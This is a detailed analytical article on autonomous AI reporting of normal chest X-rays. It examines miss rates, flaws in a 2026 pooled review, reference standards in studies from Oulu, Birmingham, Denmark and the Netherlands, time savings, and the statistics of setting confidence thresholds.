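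This is very unlikely to be true, even though "not normal" is defined broadly enough to include the scars and age-related changes that many healthy people have on their films. Vasilev and colleagues themselves cite an earlier test in which software adjusted to 100% sensitivity had a specificity of 77.4%. In *Limitations of using artificial intelligence services to analyze chest x-ray imaging* (2024), Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues found that such services tend to overdiagnose, with false alarms for collapsed lungs, nodules and consolidation.

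The number of flagged films also looks too high for a specificity of 100%. The programs flagged 45.2% of the Moscow films. Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues put the share of abnormal chest X-rays at 16.7% in *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs*. Another Russian study, *Comparison of the methods of operation of the artificial intelligence system*, states that up to 95% of screening fluorograms show no disease. If 16.7% of the Moscow films were abnormal, the programs sent about 164,000 normal films to radiologists and had a specificity of about 66%. This figure is only an illustration because the definitions may differ, but it is much more plausible than 100%.

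Most likely, nobody measured the false positives. The team wanted to know how many films the programs could take off the worklist and how many of those were abnormal, and neither question required checking the flagged films. The 54.8% is therefore a valid figure for the share of films classed as normal. But the claim that sorting was fully correct in 99.95% of cases depends on counting all 260,058 flagged films as correct.

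The misses also show that people sent for screening are not always healthy. Of the 290 significant misses, 188 were areas of infiltration or consolidation and 78 were focal opacities (small dense spots), 12 of them larger than 10 mm. Bazhin and colleagues checked the patients' histories and found that 161 of the 188 with infiltration or consolidation had signs of an acute respiratory illness. In one of them, a 28-year-old with a fever, a productive cough and crackles in the right lung, the software missed a shadow extending across several ribs. The researchers argue that these patients should have had a diagnostic examination instead of screening. A clinic that automates its check-ups would need a reliable way to keep such patients out of screening.

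The team also tried having a second program re-examine the 411 known misses. One program re-examined 358 films that the other two had missed and caught 130. A different program re-examined the remaining 53 and caught none. Bazhin and colleagues acknowledge that double reading could reduce efficiency, because the second program would also flag some normal films that the first had reported as normal. They tested double reading only on the known misses, so their experiment cannot show how far the automation share would fall below 54.8%.

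### The January 2026 review

Vasilev and colleagues combined the Moscow programme with ten other studies. They report automation shares from 15.0% to 99.8%, with a "weighted average" of 42.3%. They also report a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% and a pooled specificity of 94.8%. Several of the reviewers also worked on the Moscow programme, which they rated as at low risk of bias. Their summary table contains errors large enough to change these results.

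The review's automation shares have different denominators. For Denmark, its table gives 28.0%, which is the share of normal films that the software signed. The counts in the same row show that the software signed 130 of all 1,529 films, or 8.5%. The lower end of the range is therefore 8.5%, not the 15.0% in the review's abstract. For a British study by Annarumma and colleagues, the review gives 20.3%, but its counts give 16.9%.

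The Dutch row has a more serious fault. The review lists an automation share of 53.0%, which again matches the share of normal films signed, but the study's automation share was 18.8%. The review then reconstructs the results with 1,445 normal and 225 abnormal films, although Schalekamp and colleagues had 479 normal and 1,191 abnormal films and published how many of each the software signed. The 92% sensitivity listed for this study also matches a figure for detecting normal films at the default threshold. The software's sensitivity for abnormal films was 74% at that threshold and 95% at the strict one.

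For Dyer's 2021 study, the review gives a specificity of 98.3%, based on 570 normal films signed and 10 left unsigned. But according to Keski-Filppula and colleagues, the software removed 24.9% of the films that radiologists had confirmed as normal, so its specificity was 24.9%. The 570 signed films would be 24.9% of about 2,290 normal films, which means the software left about 1,720 to radiologists. The review's automation share of 15.0% is correct for this study, but its specificity is almost four times the correct figure.

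The upper end of the range, 99.8%, comes from an Indian study by Subramanian and colleagues, who report neither an automation share nor the number of normal films. In their paper, 99.8% is the system's precision, the share of films flagged as abnormal that really were abnormal. The review's reconstruction reproduces this precision, but it gives only 3,033 abnormal films among more than a million and a sensitivity of 66.7%, while the paper reports a sensitivity of 99.6%.

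The paper's figures imply that the system classed roughly 80% of the films as normal. Its reported precision of 99.8%, sensitivity of 99.6% and negative predictive value of 99.9% can all be true only if that is so and about 20% of the films were abnormal. Rounding alone means the share classed as normal could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Even this estimate deserves little trust, because the paper also lists recall (another word for sensitivity) of more than 100% for tuberculosis and flattened diaphragms, which is impossible. The system was also not reporting autonomously, since radiologists accepted or rejected its findings on the 157,369 films it had processed in routine use.

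These errors make the pooled results nearly useless for planning. The 42.3% is the plain average of the table's 12 rows (one study contributes two), so a sample of 810 films counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of films would give about 77%, a figure that comes almost entirely from Moscow, India and the Emirates. Correcting the Danish and Dutch rows and omitting India lowers the plain average to about 32%. Even a correct average would not describe any actual hospital, because it combines sick patients on hospital wards with people X-rayed for visas.

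The pooled specificity is worse. Of the 12 rows, only Moscow, India and Dyer's 2021 study have a specificity above 98%, and all three figures are unreliable for the reasons above. The other nine range from 28% to 79%, so the pooled 94.8% is higher than any of them. Its wide confidence interval, 53.0% to 99.7%, is at least a sign of a problem. As a check, the reviewers removed the two studies with the best results, and the pooled specificity rose to 97.5%, when one would expect it to fall.

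A hospital that relied on the pooled figure would greatly overestimate how much work the software would save. The reviewers calculate that, for 10,000 patients of whom 45% have abnormal films, software would correctly report 5,214 of the 5,500 normal films as normal. At the specificity found in Oulu, it would correctly report about 2,000.

The pooled sensitivity of 97.8% is less distorted, because the mistakes for India and the Netherlands both understate the software's performance compared with the original papers. But it averages results from different thresholds and definitions of disease, and most developers can raise sensitivity by setting the software to sign off fewer films. A hospital would learn more from the study whose patients most resemble its own, and even more from running the software on its own past films.

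### How much time this would save

An automation share of 15% doesn't mean that radiologists save 15% of the time they spend on chest X-rays. Normal films are the quickest to read, as Schalekamp and colleagues point out, so they expect the actual saving to be smaller than the 15% they calculated. The relationship is:

share of reading time saved = automation share × (average time for a signed film ÷ average time for any film)

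Suppose a department has 600 normal and 400 abnormal films, and a radiologist spends 30 seconds on each normal film and 90 seconds on each abnormal one. Reading them all takes 900 minutes. If software reports 150 of the normal films without a radiologist, it saves 75 minutes, or 8.3%. The true saving could be lower, because the films that software classifies as clearly normal may be the ones a radiologist reads fastest. Time spent auditing the software's reports would reduce it further.

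In England, automating a larger share of films could save no more time if radiologists read each film faster. If software reported 15% of the country's 8.0 million films, it would handle 1.2 million a year, nearly twice as many as at the Danish rate. If a radiologist would have spent 30 seconds on each instead of a minute, automating them would save 10,000 hours, slightly less than the 11,000 calculated earlier for the smaller share.

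Vasilev and colleagues found only one study that measured the time directly, the one from Singapore, and they cite its estimate that the software could free 77% of radiologists' time. The software could not save that much by reporting normal films alone, because it classed only 28.6% of films as normal, and these should take less time to report than the rest.

The Moscow team assumed that removing 54.8% of the films would reduce radiologists' work by the same proportion. It also calculated that costs would fall by 43.7% over the five months, after paying for the software, or by 40.4% with a second program. A health service that pays a fixed fee per report can save that money even if the films take little time to read. Where radiologists receive a salary, the hospital saves money only if it can use their freed time for other work.

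Autonomous reporting could save patients much more time than radiologists. In Singapore, the software's result was ready an average of 819 minutes, or almost 14 hours, before the radiologist approved a report. Most of that was waiting time, so a patient could have a signed report half a day earlier, while the radiologist would save only the minute or so it takes to read the film.

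## What counts as a missed finding

In the Oulu study of ChestLink, the software would have signed reports on 1,701 films, and either 0.5% or 9.2% of those reports were wrong, depending on how 147 of them are counted. In each of the 147, a radiologist had originally reported an abnormality, and two other radiologists later decided that it did not matter. Every published miss rate depends on decisions like these, and the reference standard determines who makes the decisions and what evidence they look at.

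| Reference standard | What researchers do | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | Language software sorts the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal | Radiologists leave out or miss findings, and the software misreads some reports |
| Review of disagreements | Experts re-examine films on which the software and the report differ | Nobody looks for findings that both missed |
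| Blinded panel | Experts read every film without seeing the report or the software's result | Experts lack the patient's history and often disagree with each other |
| CT or follow-up | Researchers check later scans and diagnoses | Few patients have a scan, and some disease was never visible on the film |

Some studies mix these standards. Vasilev and colleagues rated three of the 11 studies in their review as at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers in those studies may not have judged every X-ray by the same standard.

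### The original report

The radiologist's report is the easiest standard to obtain because it already exists. Most researchers cannot read thousands of reports by hand, so they use language software to classify them. Errors can therefore arise both when the radiologist writes the report and when the software classifies it.

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared one group of radiologists' labels for 1,000 chest X-rays, most of them abnormal, with another group's labels for the reports. In 239 cases, the image readers found an abnormality although the report was normal. These made up three-quarters of the 317 X-rays with normal reports. In another 194 cases, the report was abnormal but the image readers found no abnormality. In most disagreements, the reporting radiologist had left out things that needed no action,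 such as surgical staples, a worn spine or a finding unchanged since the previous X-ray.

The language software also introduced errors. The published rates imply that it missed about 95 of the 683 abnormal reports and labelled about 138 of the 317 normal ones as abnormal. Language models have improved since then. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compares the existing labels for a collection of chest CT reports with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Radiologists examined 100 disagreements, and GPT-5.4 was right in 74% of those where only one label was correct. They did not examine reports that both programs had misread.

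Better software for reading reports does not help when the report differs from the image. In a study at Cambridge University Hospitals, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labelled 650 images without seeing the reports, and the 650 reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. Of 794 findings on the images, 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. Of 618 findings in the reports, 245 (40%) were negative in the image labels.

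Part of this gap comes from radiologists naming the same finding differently. One who knows the patient's history may report consolidation where one who doesn't records only an opacity, but the film is abnormal either way. The two percentages therefore overstate how often the image and the report differ on whether a film is normal.

Reports can also be too vague for software to classify. Topff and colleagues sampled 529 reports that did not match their software's findings, and 94 of them (17.8%) used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease" or "congestion". In the NHS silent trial, Storey and colleagues excluded 412 errors made by the language software before counting missed findings.

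### Why reviewing disagreements lowers the count

Many researchers correct the original reports by having experts re-examine the films on which the software and the report disagree. This saves a great deal of work, because the experts in Oulu had to examine only 156 of 9,579 films for the main count. But it biases the result in the software's favour:

counted misses = signed films with an abnormal report − films the reviewers dismiss

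actual misses = counted misses + findings that both the software and the radiologist missed

The second line assumes that the reviewers are always right. Suppose the software signs 1,000 films, and the radiologists' reports describe an abnormality on 50 of them. Reviewers dismiss 40, so the study reports 10 misses, or 1%. If the other 950 films include 10 tumours that both the software and the radiologist overlooked, the actual figure is 2%. The reviewers don't open those 950 films, so they can only lower the count of misses from the initial 50.

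Some researchers also have an expert review films that the software flagged but the radiologist reported as normal. This too can only improve the software's results. Each film counts as a false alarm at first, and becomes a correct detection if the expert finds something the radiologist overlooked. Otherwise it remains a false alarm.

A large English trial suggests how often software and human readers may miss the same cancers. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran qXR version 4.0 on 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs had requested at five NHS trusts. By June 2025, doctors had diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients, and qXR had found nothing on the films of 55 of them. The radiologist or reporting radiographer had described an abnormality on 22 of these films and called the other 33 normal. A review of only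 the disagreements would have excluded those 33, which are 60% of the cancers the software missed.

The proportion could be lower for software that signs reports. The people who reported these films could see qXR's result, and a normal result may have reassured them. qXR was also built to detect abnormalities, not to pick out films that are normal with high confidence. Some of the 33 tumours may have been invisible to any reader.

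The follow-up was too short to find everything that both readers missed. Patients whose cancer both readers had missed waited a median of 177 days for a diagnosis, but patients X-rayed at the end of December 2024 were followed for only about 156 days.

The trial also shows that a patient can be ill even when an expert finds nothing of concern on the X-ray. Experts re-examined 26,505 films on which qXR and the report disagreed, and found nothing that needed action on 21,511 of them. Doctors later diagnosed 57 lung cancers in this group.

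### The Oulu study

Keski-Filppula and colleagues started with the original reports and reviewed the disagreements. Oxipit supplied both ChestLink and the language software that searched the reports for 75 findings. ChestLink classed 1,701 of the 9,579 films as normal. For these films, the language software classed 1,499 of the radiologists' reports as normal and 202 as abnormal.

The team found that the language software had misread 46 of the 202 reports. Two radiologists who co-wrote the study examined the other 156 films together. They dismissed the findings on 147 and upheld those on nine: four slightly enlarged hearts, four slight increases in lung opacity and one small collection of fluid.

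The team also re-read the 1,499 supposedly normal reports and found eight more that mentioned a possible abnormality, including a suspected rib fracture. The two radiologists dismissed all eight. The false omission rate therefore depends on where in this process one stops:

| What counts as a miss | Films | Share of the 1,701 signed |
|---|---|---|
| Any report the language software read as abnormal | 202 | 11.9% |
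| The same, without the 46 misread reports | 156 | 9.2% |
| The same, with the eight reports found later | 164 | 9.6% |
| Only findings the two radiologists considered significant | 9 | 0.5% |

Both 0.5% and 9.6% are open to question. Many of the dismissed findings were healed rib fractures, slight thickening of the pleura or thin strips of collapsed lung, and few GPs would want a report called wrong for omitting one. But the two radiologists also dismissed findings they thought their colleague had over-diagnosed, such as suspected opacities. They had no CT scan or follow-up to show who was right.

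Keski-Filppula and colleagues also classed every finding visible only on the side view as insignificant, because this version of ChestLink analysed only the frontal view. These findings included changes in the vertebrae and blunting of the angle at the back of the lung, where fluid collects. A finding missed for this reason could still harm the patient, who would have received a normal report. They acknowledge that the lack of side views may lead to underdiagnosis.

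Re-reading the 1,499 reports corrected the language software's errors, but nobody re-read the films, so any finding the radiologist had not mentioned stayed undetected. Alanampa, Keski-Filppula and Tervonen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence was of limited use in the quality control*, later used AI to look for overlooked nodules on nearly 10,000 films that the same primary care service took in 2021, and found nine that were clinically significant. At that rate, one or two of the 1,499 films would have an overlooked significant nodule.

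The false omission rate could be much higher for all abnormalities together. Hwang and colleagues found something relevant in 2.4% of films already reported as normal. If the same were true of these 1,499 films, there would be about 36 hidden misses and the false omission rate would be 2.6%. That estimate is probably too high, because ChestLink had also classed these films as clearly normal.

The review also inflated the specificity. The two radiologists did not examine films that ChestLink left unsigned, so a film reported as showing only a healed rib fracture counted as normal if ChestLink signed it but as abnormal if it did not. If they had examined the 4,926 unsigned films with abnormal reports and reclassified half as normal, the specificity would have fallen from 36% to about 24%, while the sensitivity would hardly have changed. Using the original reports for all films, corrected for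 the 46 misreadings, gives a sensitivity of 96.9% instead of 99.8%.

One of the five authors, Naglis Ramanauskas, worked for Oxipit. The two radiologists who reviewed the films did not, and the team declared that it had no funding. Ramanauskas's job does not show that the judgements were biased, but the low miss rate depends on dismissing 94% of the disputed findings, and it would be more convincing if people outside the study had made those decisions.

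### The Birmingham comparison

The miss rate in a larger test of ChestLink, at University Hospital Birmingham, also depends on a review of disagreements. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* previews the results that Sonam Vadera, a medical student, was to present at the RSNA meeting in December 2024. The team used language software to classify 82,761 reports on inpatients and outpatients. Clinicians had reported 37,048 films as normal, and ChestLink classed 9,821 films as high-confidence normals. ChestLink classed 426 films as normal in which clinicians had reported an abnormality, and the team considered 15 of these clinically significant.

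The 4.3% and 0.15% given for these disagreements are shares of the 9,821 films. The reviewers therefore set aside 411 of the 426 disagreements, or 96%, a proportion very close to Oulu's. The software would have signed about 12% of all the films. With only 15 misses, the rate of clinically significant misses could be anywhere from about 0.09% to 0.25%, even if the reviewers were right about every film.

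Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the study, gives different numbers in an interview, Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*. He says ChestLink classed just under 15,000 of about 140,000 eligible films from 2018 as high-confidence normals. The disagreement rate was 4% and fell to 1% after a consultant reviewed the films. These rates are much more likely to be shares of the 15,000 than of the 140,000, which would mean the consultant confirmed about 150 misses. Kale seems to apply them to all 140,000 films, but 4% of those would be 5,600, more than a third of the 15,000.

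A miss rate of 1% is nearly seven times the 0.15% in the conference preview. Besides the larger set of films, a likely reason is that Kale counted films that "should be deemed abnormal", whereas the preview counted only clinically significant misses. Both figures may be correct, but a hospital's opinion of the software would depend heavily on which one it saw.

*AI as a Medical Device for autonomous reporting of chest radiographs* (Kale, Vadera and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a supplement to the journal *Royal College of Radiologists Open*, but no full paper seems to have followed. Kale says that the team looked closely at the cases in which ChestLink and the original report disagreed. Findings that both missed would therefore go undiscovered, as in Oulu. Without a full paper, readers can't tell how the team defined clinical significance or whether the reviewers knew what the software had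 concluded.

### Normal, unremarkable and not actionable

Two reviewers who see the same things on a film may still disagree about whether it is normal. Strictly, a normal film shows no abnormality, while an "unremarkable" film may show one that doesn't matter clinically. The Danish researchers used "unremarkable" in both of their studies but treated these films in opposite ways. In 2023, they counted unremarkable films as abnormal, so ChestLink made an error if it reported one as normal. In the 2024 study, according to RSNA, unremarkable films had no clinically significant findings, and the software was supposed to identify them.

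*Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (2024) aims to set objective and reproducible criteria for "no actionable disease", the term Siemens uses. Fixed criteria make it harder to decide after the fact that a missed finding was unimportant. But they may not suit a particular patient, since whether a finding needs action often depends on the patient's history.

Kumar and colleagues note that software flags small, long-standing nodules and old rib fractures that radiologists may consider "essentially normal". A nodule that has not changed for years is usually harmless, but a new one of the same size may be an early cancer. Software without access to earlier films cannot tell the two apart, so if it reports both as unremarkable, it may miss a cancer.

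The definition also explains part of the gap between ChestLink's false omission rates in Denmark (7.7%) and Oulu (0.5%), because the Danish rate includes minor findings. Counting every finding the Oulu radiologists reported raises the Oulu rate to 9.6%. The patients differed too, so the similarity between this rate and the Danish one is partly a coincidence, but the software's performance at the two sites may have differed less than the published rates do.

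### When experts disagree

A panel that reads every film can find abnormalities that both the software and the original radiologist missed, but experts often disagree about what a film shows. In the London trial described in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, radiographers and radiologists reported the same 8,258 films and differed on 1,361 (16.5%). Thoracic radiologists then reviewed these films without knowing who had written which report, and they agreed with the radiographers as often as with the radiologists. If researchers had treated either group's reports as the truth, the other group would have seemed to make many more mistakes than it did.

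Simple agreement rates can hide this problem when most films are normal. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two radiologists each call 10% of films abnormal and agree on 90% of films. If they chose their 10% at random, they would still agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

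Fytas and colleagues used a version of kappa that also allows for "uncertain" labels. When the two Cambridge radiologists read the images, kappa was 0.67 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.15 for partly collapsed lung. When they read the reports, it was between 0.80 and 0.94 for the four findings the team studied most closely. Radiologists evidently agree much more easily when reading reports than when reading images. Even so, the reports may be inaccurate. For consolidation, the radiologists agreed almost perfectly about the reports, but the reports agreed poorly with the images (κ about 0.22).

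The choice between image and report labels can change which program looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of programs by how well they detected partly collapsed lung, first against the image labels and then against the report labels. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (about 0.21). For fluid around the lungs, the two rankings of all the programs they tested were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.96). Comparing two products can therefore mislead a hospital if their makers used different reference standards.

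Prior knowledge about a film may also influence the experts' judgment. Unlike the Danish team, Keski-Filppula and colleagues do not say whether they hid ChestLink's result from their reviewers, but hiding it would not have helped much. For the main count, the reviewers received only films that the software had classed as normal and a radiologist had reported as abnormal, so anyone who knew how the team had selected the films also knew the software's result. To prevent this, researchers can mix the disputed films with others on which the software and the radiologist agreed.

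### A standard that could settle the dispute

A more reliable study would combine a blinded panel with long follow-up. Two radiologists would independently read every film the software reported as normal, mixed with an equal number that it did not. They would see neither the original report nor the software's result, and a third radiologist would settle any disagreements. The researchers would fix the list of significant findings before anyone read a film, and would also publish the number of minor findings. They would then search CT records and the cancer registry for later diagnoses.

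The panel is necessary because follow-up misses many conditions. A patient may recover from a small pneumonia without anyone recording it. CT can confirm or rule out many findings, but doctors usually order a scan only when they have a reason to. In the English trial of qXR, only about 15% of patients had a CT scan, and none of the scans done more than 14 days after the X-ray were done because of it. Scanning everyone would avoid this bias but would expose thousands of people to additional radiation, and most of them would not benefit.

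The follow-up is necessary because the panel sees only the X-ray. If cancer appears later, radiologists can re-read the original film to check whether the tumour was visible. They should read it among films of patients who stayed healthy, because a radiologist who knows there was a tumour is more likely to see one. Not every cancer after a normal report would be the software's fault. At the rate of one in 330 for GP patients with a negative X-ray, about 30 cancers would follow 9,821 normal reports even if radiologists had written all of them.

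In a study as large as the one presented from Birmingham, two radiologists would each read 19,642 films. At a minute per film, this would take about 655 hours in total, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person, not including the third radiologist's time. Topff and colleagues' reviewer, by contrast, got through 5,289 disagreements in less than five hours. But England might save 11,000 hours a year at the Danish automation share, which is about 655 hours every three weeks.

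Reading a random sample of the films on which the software and the radiologist agreed would take less work, but a small sample would leave the miss rate uncertain. If radiologists found no misses among 1,000 such films, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would mean up to 28 hidden misses among the roughly 9,400 films in Birmingham on which ChestLink and the clinician agreed, almost twice the 15 that the team counted. If radiologists found no misses among 3,000 films, the upper limit would fall to about nine hidden misses.

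Birmingham would be a good place for the full study because its films date from 2018 and years of follow-up already exist. Kale thinks the great advantage of using old films is that researchers can find out what happened to the patients. He also says that finding the money and staff for a robust study is very difficult.

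## Where to set the confidence threshold

A stricter confidence threshold reduces the number of missed findings, but the software then signs fewer films. As the threshold loosens, each additional film signed adds more missed findings on average. In a Danish study, loosening the threshold one step from the strictest setting added one missed finding for every 16 additional films the software signed, and the next step added one for every four.

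### The Danish threshold study

The first Danish study tested ChestLink at a single setting. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared several settings of another commercial product, which was used outside its approved purpose. The product was apparently from Annalise.ai (now Harrison.ai), whose website presents the study as evidence.

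The films came from 1,961 consecutive adults (median age 72) at four hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020. Two thoracic radiologists, who did not know the software's output, labelled 1,231 films (62.8%) "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable". The unremarkable films included some with minor findings from a list fixed in advance. In the table, "abnormal" means remarkable and "normal" means unremarkable. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

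| Sensitivity | Normal films signed (specificity, 95% interval) | Abnormal films signed | Automation share | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%, 21–28%) | 1 | 9.2% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%, 43–51%) | 12 | 18.2% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%, 49–56%) | about 25 | about 21% | about 6% |

The choice between two settings depends on the films that the software signs only at the looser one. Moving from 99.9% to 99.0% adds 176 signed films, 11 of them abnormal. Moving to 98.0% adds about 54 more, about 13 of them abnormal. If a radiologist needs a minute per film, the first step saves 16 minutes for each missed finding, and the second saves about four. Some of those findings would not have mattered, and radiologists would have missed others themselves. Even so, both steps look like poor trades for hospitals with patients this ill.

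The strictest setting did much better, with a sensitivity of 99.9%, which means the software missed only one of the 1,231 abnormal films. That must be the film showing the 49-year-old woman's rib fracture, because the software missed it at every setting. The radiologist missed it too, so letting the software sign those 180 films would have added no missed findings in this sample.

### Why the software must be more sensitive than radiologists

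The hospitals' original reports missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal films, a sensitivity of 87.2%. Plesner and colleagues set the software to the same sensitivity, so it also missed 158. One thoracic radiologist then graded the missed findings by severity.

| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Original reports | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) | 0.46 |
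| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) | 0.11 |

At equal sensitivity, the software missed about twice as many critical findings as the radiologists did. Of the three differences, only this one is unlikely to be due to chance. The grader did not know whether the software or a radiologist had made each mistake, so bias against software cannot explain it.

Plesner attributes the difference to radiologists' knowledge of the patient's situation. It may also reflect radiologists' habit of leaving out findings that don't matter, which the study counts as misses. Software set to the same sensitivity misses as many findings, but it does not leave them out because they are harmless.

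Once its sensitivity reached 95.4%, the software missed no more critical findings than the reports did, but it would still have missed about 57 abnormal films. If 14 of those were critical, the critical share of misses was one in four, up from one in six at the lower sensitivity. Tightening the threshold seems to remove non-critical misses faster than critical ones.

A sensitivity of 95.4% is still too low for autonomous reporting, because radiologists would go on making their own mistakes on the unsigned films. What matters is the number of misses the software adds:

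added misses = findings on signed films that a radiologist would have reported

Matching the software's miss rate to the radiologists' does not show how many missed findings autonomous reporting would add. Suppose the software and the radiologists each miss 14 critical findings. If they miss the same 14, autonomous reporting adds none, but if the software misses 14 different ones, the total doubles to 28.

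RSNA published examples of both kinds of miss at the 98.0% setting. In a 64-year-old man, the software missed a central venous catheter that had possibly entered the wrong vein, but the radiologist had also classed that film as unremarkable. In the 67-year-old woman whose tumour resembled a thickened pleura, the radiologist had reported the finding and the patient had been referred for a CT scan. A signed normal report would have prevented that referral. The study's abstract does not give the number of critical misses that the radiologist had reported, which would be the best guide to a safe threshold.

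### The Dutch study at two thresholds

Schalekamp and colleagues collected chest X-rays from an academic hospital and a large community hospital over two weeks in October 2016. Three chest radiologists sorted 1,670 of them into five categories. The team then applied two thresholds to the output of Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 (version 3.1.4.4). One was Lunit's default, which the company designed for detecting disease, and the other was stricter.

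| What the film showed | All films | Signed at the strict threshold | Signed at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 479 | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 332 | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 501 | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,670 | 314 | 753 |

The default threshold is clearly unsuitable for signing reports. With it, the system signs 439 more films than it does at the strict threshold. Of these, 24 show an urgent finding and 70 a clinically relevant one, such as an enlarged heart. That is one urgent miss for every 18 additional films, compared with one for every 79 films at the strict threshold.

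The strict threshold has a published negative predictive value of 98% for urgent and critical findings. Schalekamp and colleagues calculated this by dividing the 254 normal films by 258, which is those films plus the four urgent misses. They left out the other 56 signed films, 45 with irrelevant findings and 11 with relevant ones, although those patients would also have received a normal report.

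The published 98% therefore doesn't describe the full set of signed reports, whose accuracy depends on which missed findings count as errors. If only urgent and critical findings count, 310 of the 314 reports were right (98.7%). If clinically relevant findings count too, 299 were right (95.2%), and if every abnormality counts, 254 were (80.9%).

Three of the four urgent misses may not have been urgent. Only two of the three radiologists considered each of them urgent, and CT scans had shown one to be a stable nodule with the features of a lymph node. All three radiologists considered the fourth miss, a mass at the root of the lung, urgent, and the software may have missed it because its list of findings does not cover that area. The software missed none of the 19 critical films, but with so few films, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

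### How many films are enough

One miss among 1,231 abnormal films is a rate of 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002% to 0.45%. At the upper end, the software would miss about one abnormal film in 220. The Danish result is therefore consistent with a sensitivity of 99.9% but does not establish it.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses among n abnormal films is (1 − p)ⁿ. Researchers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p if this chance is 5% or less, which gives the rule of three:

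n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 abnormal films if none are missed, and about 4,700 if one is. Even 3,000 is almost two and a half times as many as the Danish study had.

How long it takes to collect 3,000 abnormal films depends on what share of patients' films are abnormal. A hospital where 62.8% are abnormal, as in the Danish study, would need about 4,800 films in total, while a screening centre where 1.5% are abnormal would need 200,000.

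The order is reversed for the false omission rate. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of signed reports are wrong requires about 3,000 error-free signed reports. At the strictest setting, the Danish hospitals would need about 33,000 films to produce that many, while a screening centre that signs 71.5% of its films would need 4,200. A study large enough to establish one of the two rates may therefore be far too small to establish the other.

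### Choosing a threshold on one set of films and testing it on another

Like Wong and colleagues at IBM, the Danish and Dutch teams chose their thresholds using the same films they used to measure performance, which makes the results look better than they would on new films.

Suppose a developer ranks 99 abnormal films by abnormality score and sets the threshold just below the lowest score, so the observed miss rate is zero. Another abnormal film from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking, so it has a 1-in-100 chance of scoring lowest and being signed off as normal. The expected miss rate is therefore 1%. By the same reasoning, the Danish setting with one miss has an expected miss rate of up to 2 in 1,232, or 0.16%, about twice the observed rate.

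Researchers can avoid the problem by dividing the films into two groups, keeping each patient's films together. They choose the threshold on the first group, fix it, and count the misses in the second. Taking the second group from a later period or a different hospital makes the test harder, because it also shows whether the threshold still works when the equipment and patients change. The Danish team could have chosen the threshold at two hospitals and tested it at the other two. But this would have left only about 615 abnormal films for the test, and even finding no misses would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 0.5%.

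A manufacturer can also fix the threshold before a study begins. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* evaluated hChestXR version 1, which reports a finding if its score is above 50 out of 100, in 920 emergency patients. The researchers did not adjust that threshold, so their results do not have this bias. However, they had no access to scores of 50 or below and could not test any other threshold. A hospital using such software for autonomous reporting would need those scores to distinguish clearly normal films from barely normal ones.

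### Methods that bound the miss rate

Developers often choose the loosest threshold that meets a target on their own films. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this does not guarantee the target on new cases: the error measured in a finite sample fluctuates by chance. The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) corrects for this by demanding a slightly better result on the sample. For missed findings, the correction amounts to pretending that the software missed one more abnormal film than it did:

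(abnormal films signed + 1) ÷ (abnormal films + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The developer chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies this condition. With the 1,231 abnormal Danish films and a target of 0.1%, the software must not miss any. The strictest Danish setting fails because its one miss gives 2 ÷ 1,232, or 0.16%. For a target of 1%, the software can miss up to 11 films, so the 99.0% setting, with 12 misses, narrowly fails.

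*Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies the method to lung nodules. The method's guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of scores, but it requires exchangeability, which means that swapping new films with those used to set the threshold would not change the probabilities. A new X-ray machine, older patients or an influenza season can break this assumption. *Conformal Risk Control* includes extensions for such shifts, but a hospital would have to estimate how its new films differ from the old ones.

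The guarantee is also an average over many possible samples, so the miss rate at a particular hospital may be higher. If a hospital sets the threshold so that the software misses none of 1,231 abnormal films, the expected miss rate is 0.08%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.24%. A conformal guarantee of 0.1% therefore needs only 999 abnormal films, while 95% confidence that a particular threshold meets that target needs about 3,000. The average also covers all diseases together, so software could meet the target while missing many small tumours if tumours were rare among the abnormal films.

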